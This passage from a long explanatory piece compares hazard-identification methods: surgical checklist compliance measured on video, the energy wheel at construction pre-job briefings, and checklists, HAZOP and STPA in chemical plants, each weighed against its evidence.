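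Møller and colleagues filmed 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room in Copenhagen, where cameras had already been running for nearly a year. They compared the recordings with the boxes nurses had ticked in the patients' electronic records. On average, nurses had ticked 89% of the checklist items, but the recordings showed teams completing 47%.

| Item | Heard on video | Ticked in the record |
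|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time out | 100% | 100% |
| Pulse oximeter working | 2% | 80% |
| Instruments, needles and sponges counted | 42% | 100% |
| Team members introduced | 7% | 96% |
| Surgeon reviews critical events | 69% | 91% |
| Anaesthetist reviews critical events | 22% | 89% |
| Equipment problems | 8% | 95% |
| Concerns for recovery | 64% | 98% |

The percentages for sign-out items (the counts, equipment problems and concerns for recovery) cover only the operations that had a sign out, 36 on video and 42 in the records.

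Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud during the correct pause, so the figure of 47% does not mean that teams left out half of the safeguards. Staff counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. They also checked the oximeter but didn't mention it. In these cases the tick in the record may be true, although a count done too early could miss a sponge used later.

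The open questions leave less room for this defence, because a discussion has to happen aloud. The anaesthetist's review of critical events was ticked for 40 operations but heard in only ten, so at least 30 of the ticks record a conversation that did not happen at that pause. Some of these teams may have discussed the same concerns earlier, but a manager reading the records would conclude that nearly every team had looked for unusual risks, when many had not done so at the agreed time.

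A hospital's compliance rate depends on whether it records that the time out took place, how many items the team covered, or how many of the people present stopped to listen. In *The Operating Room Black Box*, a video study from an American hospital, every team held a time out, so compliance by the first measure was 100%. Of those present, 98% paid attention, but teams covered only 61% of the items.

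*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 212 operations on blood vessels at a Belgian hospital. Teams reported completing an average of 95.5% of the time-out items, but video recordings showed them completing 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and to complete it thoroughly. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the study, raises the possibility that the checklist had become a habit.

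Teams elsewhere also often skip open items. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* includes observations of operations at five sites in China, where teams completed three of the sign-out items more than 97% of the time but discussed equipment problems in 66% of operations and concerns about recovery in only 28%. China's health ministry appears to have left both discussions out of its version of the checklist. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, reports that teams started the checklist in over 90% of operations but completed less than half of the sign out.

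Superficial completion of the checklist probably occurred in Ontario in 2010, but this is unproven because no one filmed the operating rooms. If it was common, the Ontario study is weak evidence of the checklist's effect when teams use it properly. The study is still good evidence of what a government can expect from requiring hospitals to use a checklist and report their own compliance.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

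Reviews since the Ontario study on balance suggest a benefit, but most of the studies they cover are weak. *Effect of using a safety checklist on patient complications after surgery* (Gillespie, Chaboyer and Thalib, 2014) combined earlier results and found fewer complications where hospitals had introduced a checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. A later review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), found little research on how teams complete the checklist in practice and whether this changes its effect.

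The newest work has not settled the dispute. *Transforming surgical care and safety* (2025) argues that regular use of the checklist can improve results in low- and middle-income countries, but it is a narrative review and adds no trial. The video studies show that many teams use the checklist poorly, but they are observational. Teams that use it well may differ in other ways, so these studies cannot show how many deaths better use would prevent. Randomised research has continued on a different kind of list, which patients fill in themselves. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy*, part of a larger trial, describes 26 items for before surgery and 22 for afterwards, on subjects such as medicines and possible complications. Its results concern patients' understanding of health information, so they cannot show whether the WHO list saves lives.

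WHO has kept the 2009 edition in circulation, and hospitals make their own changes. The Copenhagen hospital's version had grown to 28 items.

The checklist probably reduces complications where teams had been leaving out effective safeguards and receive help in using it. The near-halving of deaths reported in 2009 is a poor guide to what a hospital with good existing practice should expect. Requiring hospitals to use the checklist may achieve very little if the only check on compliance is self-reported figures.

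### Why surgery suits a checklist

Wound infection is an almost ideal hazard for a closed question. It is common enough that a hospital can tell within a few months whether cases are falling. The remedy is well understood, and earlier trials that Haynes and colleagues cite found that giving antibiotics properly cut infections by 33% to 88%. The obvious time to ask is just before the incision. Staff already know that they should give antibiotics, but have difficulty doing so every time.

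Only the checklist's open questions are likely to bring up an unprecedented hazard. The eight-hospital and Ontario studies did not record teams' answers to these questions, so they cannot show whether anyone found a new hazard, or even a known one missing from the list. The time outs in Copenhagen typically lasted about 40 seconds, which may be enough for a surgeon to mention a risk they have already noticed. Working out how an unfamiliar procedure could fail takes much longer, and some hospitals have teams do this separately, well before the patient arrives.

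## Hazard prompts for construction crews

Unlike an operating theatre, a building site can change within a day, and several crews may work a few metres apart. Many construction firms therefore hold a pre-job briefing, a short meeting in which the people about to do a task work out what could hurt them. The briefing resembles the surgical time out, but finding hazards is one of its main purposes.

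The *High Quality Pre-Job Safety Meetings Guide*, from the Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA) at the University of Colorado Boulder, explains how to run these meetings. A foreman or supervisor leads the meeting at the work location immediately before work starts. The crew breaks the job into steps and discusses the hazards of each, then surrounding hazards such as weather or a neighbouring crew. They pick out anything that could kill someone and agree how to control it. They also discuss what might change during the day and when they would stop work. A worker who mentions "slips and trips" should also say where, for instance at a cable tray lying across a walkway.

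Hallowell and Hansen (2016), in *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, estimate that about a quarter of construction hazards cannot be identified during design, so some hazard identification has to happen on site.

### Energy sources as prompts

A crew could hold its briefing around a form that lists specific hazards. Critics cited in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) argue that workers using such forms look only for the listed hazards, and that a fully ticked form can give them a false sense of security. The car experiment is consistent with this criticism.

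The main alternative is the energy wheel, a circle of symbols for ten sources of energy: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. "Mechanical" includes rotating parts and compressed springs. The wheel draws on William Haddon's 1973 theory that injuries result from energy reaching the body in a harmful way. The engineering professor Matthew Hallowell believes the oil company Chevron may have been the first to use the wheel, according to *A Bold New Vision for Construction Safety*, a review of his 2025 book in the trade magazine ENR. An article he wrote in 2021 helped the wheel spread among contractors.

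People can get hurt on a building site in many ways, but only a few kinds of energy cause the injuries. A list of specific hazards covers only those its writer foresaw. The energy wheel only has to include the right kind of energy. The crew, who can see the site, then look for every place where that energy is present and ask how it could reach somebody, so a general word can lead them to a hazard that is not on any form. Chemical engineers use guide words in a similar way.

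The wheel also gives people a reason to keep looking for hazards. *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (Albert, Jeelani and Han, 2020) describes how workers without guidance often stop after naming a few generic hazards, such as trips and falls, or watch the main task and ignore the area around it.

CSRA recommends that workers name every hazard they can think of before going through the wheel. The leader speaks last, adding and explaining any hazards the crew missed, because the others might simply agree if the leader went first.

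### Lifting a pipe into a trench

In this invented example, a crew is about to use an excavator to lower a concrete pipe into a trench two metres deep, beside a road. One worker will stand in the trench to guide the pipe and trim its end with a petrol saw. The firm's lifting form lists five hazards: damaged slings, people under the load, overhead power lines, an unguarded trench edge and trip hazards. The crew checks all five and then works through the wheel.

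| Energy source | Hazards the form brings up | Further hazards the crew might find |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | The pipe falls on someone; someone trips or falls into the trench | Stones roll in from the heap of excavated soil |
| Motion | None | The pipe swings and pins the worker against the trench wall; a car leaves the road |
| Mechanical | None | The saw blade kicks back |
| Electrical | The excavator touches an overhead line | The pipe hits a cable that the digging exposed |
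| Pressure | None | The trench wall collapses; a hydraulic hose bursts |
| Temperature | None | Spilt petrol catches fire on the hot saw |
| Chemical | None | Exhaust from the saw collects in the trench; cutting the concrete releases silica dust |
| Biological | None | Sewage seeps in from an old drain |
| Radiation | None | Sunburn |
| Sound | None | The saw damages the worker's hearing and drowns out shouted warnings |

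The form's most serious omission is trench wall collapse. CSRA's guide lists excavations among its examples of life-threatening hazards, so a good form for this job would mention them. But whoever wrote the lifting form may have assumed that the digging form would cover the trench. Uddin and colleagues class unstable soil as a pressure hazard, though a worker might just as easily think of it as a gravity hazard. Either category works here, because the crew only has to name the hazard once.

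The saw exhaust is a better example of what prompts can add. A form for lifting would probably not mention it, and a form for saws might not either, because the danger comes from using the saw in a trench. Still, people have long known that engine exhaust is poisonous in confined spaces. All the hazards in the last column are similarly unlisted but have precedents.

The wheel also covers both sunburn and a trench collapse that could bury someone. A crew that gave all ten categories equal time would spend too little on the trench wall, which is one reason to identify life-threatening hazards separately.

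### What crews found before and after

The main field tests appear in the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013), by a team that included Hallowell and the engineer Alex Albert. The team built three tools around the ten energy sources and tested each with six crews, three at each of two American industrial sites. The 18 crews came from trades such as piping, electrical work and insulation.

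Two safety managers and a researcher watched each crew for a four-hour work period and recorded the hazards its members encountered. The researchers then compared this record with what the crew had said in its briefing. A crew that named eight of 20 hazards scored 40%. The score directly measures coverage of the hazards the observers recorded, but it leaves out any that workers noticed and did not mention.

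The three crews at each site worked as usual for six periods, then received the tool one crew at a time, two periods apart. Each crew's scores rose when it received the tool. Better weather or a new manager would probably have raised all three crews' scores at about the same time, so this evidence is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison like the one in the eight hospitals.

The table gives simple averages for the six crews that used each tool.

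| Tool | What came with the energy prompts | Hazards named before | Hazards named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing scorecard | Ratings of the quality of each briefing, with goals and feedback | 39% | 64% |
| Virtual building site | A computer game in which workers search for hazards and learn what they missed | 44% | 74% |
| Hazard board | A magnetic board with energy symbols, which the crew can update during the job | 52% | 76% |

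Across all 18 crews, the average share of hazards named rose from 45% to 71%. Every crew improved, though one still named only 53% afterwards. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, report a weighted gain of 31% for the scorecard. The unweighted average gain was 25 percentage points.

With the hazard board, crews could also add hazards they noticed after work had begun, as long as nobody had yet been exposed to them. This raised their average from 76% to 82%. CSRA says that about a third of the hazards on a site relate to changing conditions, so crews are unlikely to find every hazard through a briefing alone.

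The team also showed the crews photographs of other building sites, one random set before they received the tool and another afterwards. All 18 crews did better the second time. This suggests they had learned something they could apply elsewhere, and had not just become familiar with their own site.

The tests cannot show how much of the gain came from the prompts, because each tool combined them with something else, such as feedback or a game. No crew received the energy wheel alone, and none received a specific checklist for comparison. The Construction Industry Institute advises against converting the briefing scorecard into a checklist because the team thought much of its value lay in its detail and in the process of rating a meeting, but this was a judgement from field experience.

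Two smaller pieces of evidence give energy prompts a little support. Hallowell and Hansen found that designers could identify 38% of construction hazards from design documents, and that energy prompts improved their skill by 27%. Tixier, Albert and Hallowell (2017), in *Proposing and Validating a New Way of Construction Hazard Recognition Training*, tested 84 engineering students over three weeks. Training based on energy sources raised their hazard recognition by 67.8% on average, while a standard safety lecture had no significant effect. But this study compared two kinds of teaching, so it doesn't show how the wheel would compare with a good checklist at a briefing.

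It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The field tests took about two weeks at each site, and the first crew had its tool for ten work periods but the third for only six. The student experiment found that the effect lasted, but it ran for only three weeks. A crew that has used the same wheel every morning for a year may go through it as mechanically as some surgical teams go through their checklist.

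### Hazards that crews still miss

Construction workers notice hazards from some kinds of energy much more easily than others. Uddin and colleagues showed photographs of building work to 287 workers from 57 American workplaces. The workers recognised 60% of gravity hazards and between 42% and 45% of those involving electricity, temperature or motion. They recognised only 15% of pressure hazards, 9% of chemical hazards and 5% of radiation hazards. The pressure and radiation figures are rough because the photographs contained only five hazards of each kind. The chemical figure may be too low because fumes are hard to see in photographs.

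Albert, Pandit and Patil (2020), in *Focus on the fatal-four*, sorted the hazards differently, apparently using the same workers and photographs. American safety training concentrates on four leading causes of death in construction: falls, being struck by something, being caught in or between things, and electrocution. Workers recognised 57% of hazards from these four groups but only 18% of the rest. The short official list may have drawn attention away from other hazards, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the four may simply be easier to spot. Workers also recognised temperature hazards, which are not among the four, about as often as electrical ones.

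*Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* (2017), which reanalysed the field tests with 103 workers, found that chemical, radiation, biological and temperature hazards were the least recognised both before and after crews received the tools, even though prompts might be expected to help most with neglected categories. The wheel includes the word "chemical", but a crew can't learn from that word that cutting concrete releases silica. The leader's turn at the end matters because somebody at the briefing has to know this already.

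Other hazards do not fit the wheel. The worker in the trench may have started yesterday and not know the hand signals, or the foreman may be behind schedule and decide not to support the trench wall. Uddin and colleagues left stress, conflict at work and pressure from management out of their study because they looked only at physical hazards. Other parts of the briefing can bring up some of these problems. CSRA has leaders find out how experienced the crew is and settle who does what, but a firm that used only the wheel would leave out those steps.

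The scoring has a related weakness. Seventeen safety professionals used the energy sources as a guide to list the hazards in the photographs. A hazard that was not a form of energy was therefore unlikely to be listed, and nobody could lose marks for missing an unlisted hazard. Albert and colleagues added hazards that the workers themselves had found, which helps if the experts overlooked something. The observers in the field tests watched real work, but they too could record only the hazards they recognised. A crew that named seven out of ten recorded hazards would score 70%, even if there were actually 14 hazards and the crew had found only 50% of them.

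These studies also can't show whether the wheel helps people find unprecedented hazards, because a hazard that none of the experts recognised would not be in the benchmark. The wheel might help, since a crew faced with an unfamiliar machine can still ask what energy it stores and where that energy could go.

### From noticing a hazard to preventing an injury

After a crew identifies an unsupported trench wall as a hazard, someone still has to support it. Hallowell's book proposes a separate measure for this, the share of life-threatening hazards on a site that have a direct control, such as a guard rail. ENR reports that "mature" North American companies generally score between 60% and 70%, which leaves about a third of their life-threatening hazards without adequate control. Heavy vehicles moving near people on foot are especially difficult to control, even when everyone knows the danger.

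The newest study, by Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025) in *Annual Safety in Practice Report*, compared recordable injury rates at 14 companies that had adopted the energy wheel and 13 that had not. It used records from 2018 to 2024 covering 2.87 billion hours of work. The recordable injury rate counts injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. Among adopters, the rate fell by an average of 0.43 relative to a baseline of 1.00, and the fall grew over time. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

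A reduction of 43% would be very large for a set of prompts, and Oguz Erkal and colleagues do not claim that the wheel caused it. Companies that adopt the wheel often run other safety programmes too. The injury rate also depends on which injuries people report. It rose by about 30% at companies that had stopped trusting it as a measure of safety, which Oguz Erkal and colleagues think was probably due to more complete reporting. If reporting habits can change the rate that much, they could also explain part of the fall among companies using the wheel. Most recordable injuries are not life-threatening, so the lower rate is weak evidence of fewer deaths.

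The report comes from CSRA, which promotes the wheel, and Albert or Hallowell co-wrote most of the earlier studies. A trial in which researchers with no stake in the method gave some crews the wheel and others a well-made checklist would be more informative than another before-and-after comparison.

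## Chemical plants: from checklists to HAZOP

The designers of a chemical plant have to look for hazards while the plant is still a set of drawings, and a mistake they miss may stay in the pipework for decades. Process engineers first relied on checklists for this. In the 1960s they developed a more demanding method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies general prompts to each part of the design.

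### Checklists for familiar plants

An engineering checklist passes on lessons from running earlier plants. DOE (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook, describes how the department's contractors should use one. Engineers walk through the plant, compare it with each item and note anything that doesn't match.

A checklist question can let one plant learn from another's bad experience. The handbook applies one checklist to two small systems. The first supplies hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and highly toxic chemical, to a reactor, and the second adds chlorine to cooling water. One item is whether staff check each delivery. Staff at the chlorine system do, because its supplier once sent a cylinder of phosgene, a poison gas. Deliveries to the hydrogen fluoride system go unchecked because its supplier has never caused a problem, and the analysts suggest finding out what would happen if a cylinder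 held something else.

DOE recommends checklists as a cost-effective way to find "common and customarily recognized hazards", especially in designs that a company or its industry already knows well. Less experienced engineers can apply a finished list "if necessary", but DOE wants people with extensive experience of the process to write it and an independent analyst to review the results.

Trevor Kletz, safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), was less enthusiastic. In ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96*, from February 1977, he included checklists among the ways to identify hazards, along with noticing obvious ones, such as that a mixture of air and hydrocarbons might explode. He objected that hazards missing from a checklist "do not get spotted". People add items to prevent this, and eventually the list is so long that nobody wants to use it. On this reasoning,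 a checklist is enough when the important hazards are well known and few enough to fit on a usable list, which is close to DOE's advice.

Two incidents in the same newsletter show how a reasonable check can miss a hazard. One tank had a vent that let in enough air for a pump removing 30 cubic metres of liquid an hour. Someone connected a pump that could remove 65, nobody checked the vent, and the tank collapsed inwards. If a form had asked whether the tank had a clear vent, the operators could truthfully have answered yes. Staff at another tank regularly looked through the vent pipe to make sure it was clear, but they did not see a transparent plug of polymer that had almost blocked it. They now push a wooden rod through the pipe as well.

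### ICI's phenol plant

In the early 1960s chemical companies were building much larger plants than before, and some worked badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that one of ICI's new plants took about three years to reach full capacity. ICI abandoned another in 1967 or 1968, within six months of starting it up. Crawley does not blame checklists for either failure, but a checklist based on smaller plants could give only limited help to the designers of these larger ones.

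*PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) traces HAZOP to 1963, when three people at ICI met regularly for several months to examine the design of a new phenol plant. They started with critical examination, a technique for questioning each part of a plan and considering the alternatives. Later they asked instead how the plant might deviate from its design. An engineer can answer this without knowing of any previous accident, so finding a hazard no longer depended entirely on someone having already recorded it.

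Crawley dates the beginnings of HAZOP to 1964 and says ICI tried the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968. ICI first called the meetings "operability studies". Miller and Lakhani credit Kletz with introducing the name HAZOP in course notes published in 1983, though it had already appeared in his newsletter inside ICI in 1977.

### How a HAZOP works

The team first divides the plant into sections called nodes. A node might be a single pipe or a pump with the vessels on either side. DOE's chlorine system could form one, two or three nodes. The team may overlook deviations in large nodes, while small ones make the study tedious and can separate a cause from its effects downstream.

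For each node, the team states the design intent, or what that part of the plant is supposed to do. It then combines guide words with parameters such as flow, pressure, temperature, level and time. The usual guide words are "none" (or "no"), "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". For example, combining "more" with "temperature" gives high temperature. Some pairs are meaningless, and Crawley criticises leaders who waste a team's time by reading out every pair.

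The team looks for realistic causes of each deviation and works out its consequences. At this stage it assumes that active protection, such as relief valves and automatic shutdowns, does not work, because a good safety device could otherwise hide how serious the hazard is. The team then considers whether the existing safeguards are adequate. If the safeguards are inadequate, or if nobody knows the consequences, the team records an action for management. The action usually describes the problem and leaves the choice of solution to others.

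In this invented example, a plant makes ethanolamines, which are used in detergents. It pumps ethylene oxide from a storage tank into a reactor containing ammonia and water. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling system removes. The feed line's design intent is to carry two tonnes of ethylene oxide an hour from the tank to the reactor.

| Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence without protection | Existing safeguard | Action |
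|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Someone leaves a valve closed while the pump runs | The pump heats the trapped ethylene oxide, which can decompose explosively | Temperature alarm on the pump | Consider stopping the pump automatically when flow stops |
| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system removes it, and the reactor may burst | Relief valve on the reactor | Check that the relief valve is large enough for this case |
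| Reverse flow | The pump stops while pressure is higher in the reactor than in the tank | Ammonia enters the storage tank and reacts with a much larger quantity of ethylene oxide | One non-return valve | Consider a second valve of a different type |
| Other than the intended flow | The supplier delivers the wrong chemical | An unexpected reaction starts in the tank or the reactor | Delivery papers | Consider testing each delivery before unloading |

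"Reverse" is particularly useful here. A feed line is meant to carry liquid one way, so little in the design documents would make anyone think about backward flow. ICI's newsletter describes a plant where a non-return valve failed when a pump stopped. High-pressure gas flowed back up the line and drove the pump and its motor backwards at high speed, damaging the motor beyond repair. Kletz advised regular inspection where a non-return valve's failure could be serious, and suggested considering two in series, preferably of different types so the same fault would not disable both.

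"Other than" also covers flow to the wrong place and any state other than normal running, such as start-up or maintenance. Early studies concentrated on large plants running steadily. Crawley says that a batch process needs a different approach, in which the team examines each step separately, and that teams in the 1980s often missed possible outcomes because they treated batches like continuous production.

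A team needs to know enough chemistry to answer the questions that guide words prompt. A team that didn't know how ethylene oxide reacts with ammonia might record reverse flow as a nuisance. In DOE's partial study of the hydrogen fluoride feed line, the team did not know what would happen downstream if the flow stopped, so they wrote "consequences unknown" and set an action to find out. They recorded no cause for reverse flow. A separate what-if analysis of the whole system included a loss of the nitrogen pressure that pushes the hydrogen fluoride along, and listed contamination of the nitrogen supply with hydrogen fluoride as a possible result. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the HAZOP sheet covered only one line, but they show how much the findings depend on where a team draws its boundaries.

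HAZOP also identified a hazard 26 years before it contributed to the Deepwater Horizon accident. Crawley describes a 1984 study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform, in which the team realised that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in the degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud. The designers made the seal deeper. In 2010, hydrocarbons blew through the seal of a standard degasser on the Deepwater Horizon rig and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley believes that the Clyde changes, which also included a safer system for diverting gas, could have reduced the damage and possibly prevented the loss of the rig. At least one team therefore already knew about the degasser hazard, even if checklists did not include it.

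### What-if analysis and the combined method

What-if analysis is a less structured alternative to HAZOP. A group of experienced people go through the process and ask questions such as "What if valve X fails open?" They can raise concerns in any form and add questions as they think of them. DOE considers the method powerful when the team is experienced and well organised, but likely to give incomplete results otherwise.

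Teams can also combine the two simpler methods by brainstorming first and then using a checklist to fill the gaps. The checklist can be shorter and more general than one used alone. Brainstorming first gives the team a chance to think of something the checklist's author did not. Construction crews get similar advice to name hazards before turning to the energy wheel. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) also adds prompts to what-if questions, and researchers have measured its coverage in hospitals.

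In DOE's hydrogen fluoride example, the team first asked eight what-if questions, including what would happen if moisture entered a cylinder or the heating jacket corroded through. The checklist then led them to ask what would happen if a relief valve failed to open, or if an operator disconnected an empty cylinder without first closing its valve. Either event could kill someone. The second is an ordinary mistake that engineers thinking about corrosion and chemistry could easily overlook.

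The table gives DOE's descriptions and its estimates of the time a team spends on the analysis itself, not counting preparation and writing up.

| Method | Expertise needed | Small or simple system | Large or complex process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An engineer who knows the process, with independent review | 4 to 8 hours | 3 to 5 days | Answers such as yes, no or "needs more information", and a list of deficiencies |
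| What-if | A team experienced in engineering and operations | 4 to 8 hours | 3 to 5 days | Questions, consequences, safeguards and suggestions |
| What-if/checklist | A qualified team, usually smaller than for HAZOP | 6 to 12 hours | 4 to 7 days | A what-if table with gaps filled from the checklist |
| HAZOP | Experts in design, engineering, operations and maintenance | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 4 weeks | Deviations with causes, consequences, safeguards and actions |

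Most of these estimates come from a 1992 industry guide, but the difference in effort is clear. Writing up a HAZOP of a complex process can take another two to six weeks. Engineers have repeatedly tried to automate parts of the work, and some newer systems also use the results to help diagnose faults while the plant is running.

Long studies are tiring, and DOE recommends no more than three consecutive days of HAZOP meetings. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and advises the leader to stop then, even if the team is halfway through a node. The leader also needs to notice a raised eyebrow or a slight shake of the head, since a junior member may be reluctant to contradict a senior one aloud.

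The American safety rule for plants that handle certain listed chemicals allows any of the four methods, but requires a team that includes someone with experience of the process. HAZOP does not replace simpler lists, because it typically leaves out everyday workplace hazards such as rotating machinery and hot surfaces, and long-term ones such as noise. A construction crew might find all of these with the energy wheel.

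### Hazards that HAZOP teams missed

Measuring how much a HAZOP misses requires a second analysis of the same plant. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared completed HAZOPs of three oil and gas facilities with a later "cold eyes" analysis, which did not start from the HAZOP's findings. The later analysis used a method called process flow failure modes. Before the team meets, an analyst follows the material through the plant and lists component failures and operator mistakes that could cause an accident. The team then works out the consequences and adds any missing causes.

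| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed later | What the later analysis involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 62 | 93 | The list prepared before a meeting |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 | The list prepared before a meeting |
| Delayed coking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke | 688 | 1,470 | A full team review |
| Total | 822 | 1,682 | |

At the coking unit, the HAZOP team missed 1,024 of the causes on the later team's list and found 95 that the later team missed. The HAZOP identified just over a third of all the causes found by either team.

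MacGregor counted causes, and several causes can lead to the same accident, so this very low figure does not mean that two thirds of the hazards went unnoticed. The later review produced over twice as many causes but only about a third more recommendations, perhaps because many of the additional causes already had adequate safeguards. MacGregor points out, however, that the company had acted on some of the HAZOP's recommendations before the later review. MacGregor is also promoting the later method, and decided which causes counted as the same.

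Some of the omissions were still serious. The HAZOP of the coking unit did not consider a fire around the equipment, and missed the danger of excess pressure if a tube burst inside a heat exchanger. The team also assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings, whereas the later team had someone check on site. A HAZOP team could have made the same check, so this part of the difference has little to do with guide words. The HAZOP of the heavy oil facility, however, found five causes that an analyst could not have found from the drawings alone. They involved matters such as maintenance and the location of equipment, which only the people who worked there could have pointed out.

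MacGregor also cites a review of 21 major American accidents between 1998 and 2008, which together killed 39 people. The most frequent contributing factor was that an earlier hazard analysis had failed to identify a credible cause. The review shows that such omissions can be deadly, but it covers only accidents, so it cannot show how often hazard analyses succeed.

Some of the hazards that teams leave out are well known. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026), based on a consultancy's experience of thousands of studies, estimates that fewer than about 30% of analyses deal with damage from causes such as corrosion, erosion and vibration. This omission is unusual because the industry's guidelines have explained how to analyse such damage since 1991.

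Miller and Lakhani, who are also consultants, describe ten common oversights in hazard analyses of all kinds but don't measure how often each occurs. Several concern the search for hazards. Teams forget to ask where a relief valve will discharge, or discuss large leaks and ignore pinholes. They also dismiss a severe accident because it would need two things to go wrong at once, though major accidents have often involved several failures.

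More than half of the ten problems concern what the team writes down or what managers do afterwards. A team may record only "potential overpressurization", so a later reader cannot tell how high the team thought the pressure could go. A vessel may only bulge at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, but it will almost certainly burst at 3.5 times. In other cases, managers reject recommendations without giving a valid reason, so finding the hazard achieves nothing.

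For severe accidents, Miller and Lakhani suggest starting from the consequence. If nobody can think why a compressor might vibrate badly enough to cause a leak, the team should assume that it has happened and ask how they would detect it and limit the harm. A pre-mortem also assumes a failure, but participants then try to explain it. Starting from the consequence can lead the team to add a vibration sensor or gas detector even if the cause remains unknown.

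### Repeating the study

American rules require companies to revalidate these analyses at least every five years, and later HAZOPs tend to find less. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that at ExxonMobil each repeat study of the same unit found substantially fewer medium and higher risks. Kenny attributes this to the earlier studies, which had led the company to deal with the larger risks. That is plausible, but the numbers would also fall if teams asking the same questions about the same drawings missed the same hazards each time.

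ExxonMobil's site at Fawley in England therefore tried a "Delta HAZOP", which examines only what has changed since the last study. It can be used on units that have already had at least two full HAZOPs, and the company alternates between the two kinds. Delta HAZOPs halved the review time but needed more preparation, and Kenny acknowledges that they miss anything the previous team did not find.

Operating data made up for some of this. On one unit, liquid could overflow from tall towers whose safety valves opened to the air, as happened in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. An earlier assessment had rated the risk as low, partly because it relied on operators responding to a high-level alarm. Records showed that the alarm that sounded most often had gone off 14 times since then, often because interruptions to the steam supply had forced the unit to shut down and restart. Its sensor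 was also within the normal operating range, so operators could get used to hearing the alarm. The team raised the rating to medium, which counted as eight medium risks because the unit had eight similar towers.

The previous HAZOP had already identified this hazard, so Fawley's main discovery was that it had become more likely. The drawings did not show this because the design had not changed. This supports adding questions about alarms, shutdowns and near misses to a repeat study, even one that covers all the guide words again.

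### When the design itself is the hazard

Guide words direct a search for deviations from the design intent, so a team can go through every deviation and still miss the problem if the intent itself is unsafe. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (MIT, 2026) that this limitation matters more as software controls more of the plant. Software usually causes an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous, rather than by breaking down as a pump does.

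Leveson's main illustration is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were warming up reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene after replacing the catalyst. Everyone believed the two could not react, because tests had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst did react, and gas built up. When liquid rose too high in a nearby vessel, an automatic system closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

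The two materials had reacted before. The changed catalyst had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion. A team asking about an unintended reaction would have needed this information whether it used HAZOP or any other method.

Leveson proposes her own method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The team first defines the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands (such as operators, software and managers) and what information comes back to them. Next they ask when each command, or its absence, would be unsafe. Finally they work out how that could happen.

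On the ethylene oxide feed line, an STPA team might examine the command that stops the pump when the reactor gets too hot. If the software stops the pump but leaves the feed valve open, ammonia could flow back towards the tank, even though the software, the pump and the control valve have all worked as specified. A HAZOP team could find the same hazard under "reverse flow", provided somebody thought of the shutdown as a possible cause, whereas STPA examines the shutdown command directly.

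Leveson's evidence that this makes a difference is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues of two analyses of a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system. A qualified HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, but missed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when a reactor shut down automatically. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same system using only information from before start-up, and without knowing about the fire. It identified the fire's causes and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and time.

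This is good evidence that experienced HAZOP teams can miss faults in automatic controls that another method can find, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. The comparison concerned one system where HAZOP was already known to have missed a fault, so STPA could only equal or beat it on that fault. Leveson reports that both methods found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but does not say how many hazards HAZOP found and STPA missed. A fairer test would apply both methods to many plants before anyone knew which would have accidents. Leveson describes HAZOP as very powerful and says that comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

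HAZOP's defenders had answered parts of the objection before Leveson's paper appeared. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, argues that reviewers should first check whether a design will work, and the HAZOP team should then try to "break" it. A company that skips the design review, or holds the HAZOP before the drawings and control plans are ready, is misusing the method. On this view, finding a flawed intent is mainly the reviewers' job. The advice is sensible, but the fertiliser plant's HAZOP had experienced leaders and followed industry standards, so careless practice is unlikely to explain that omission.

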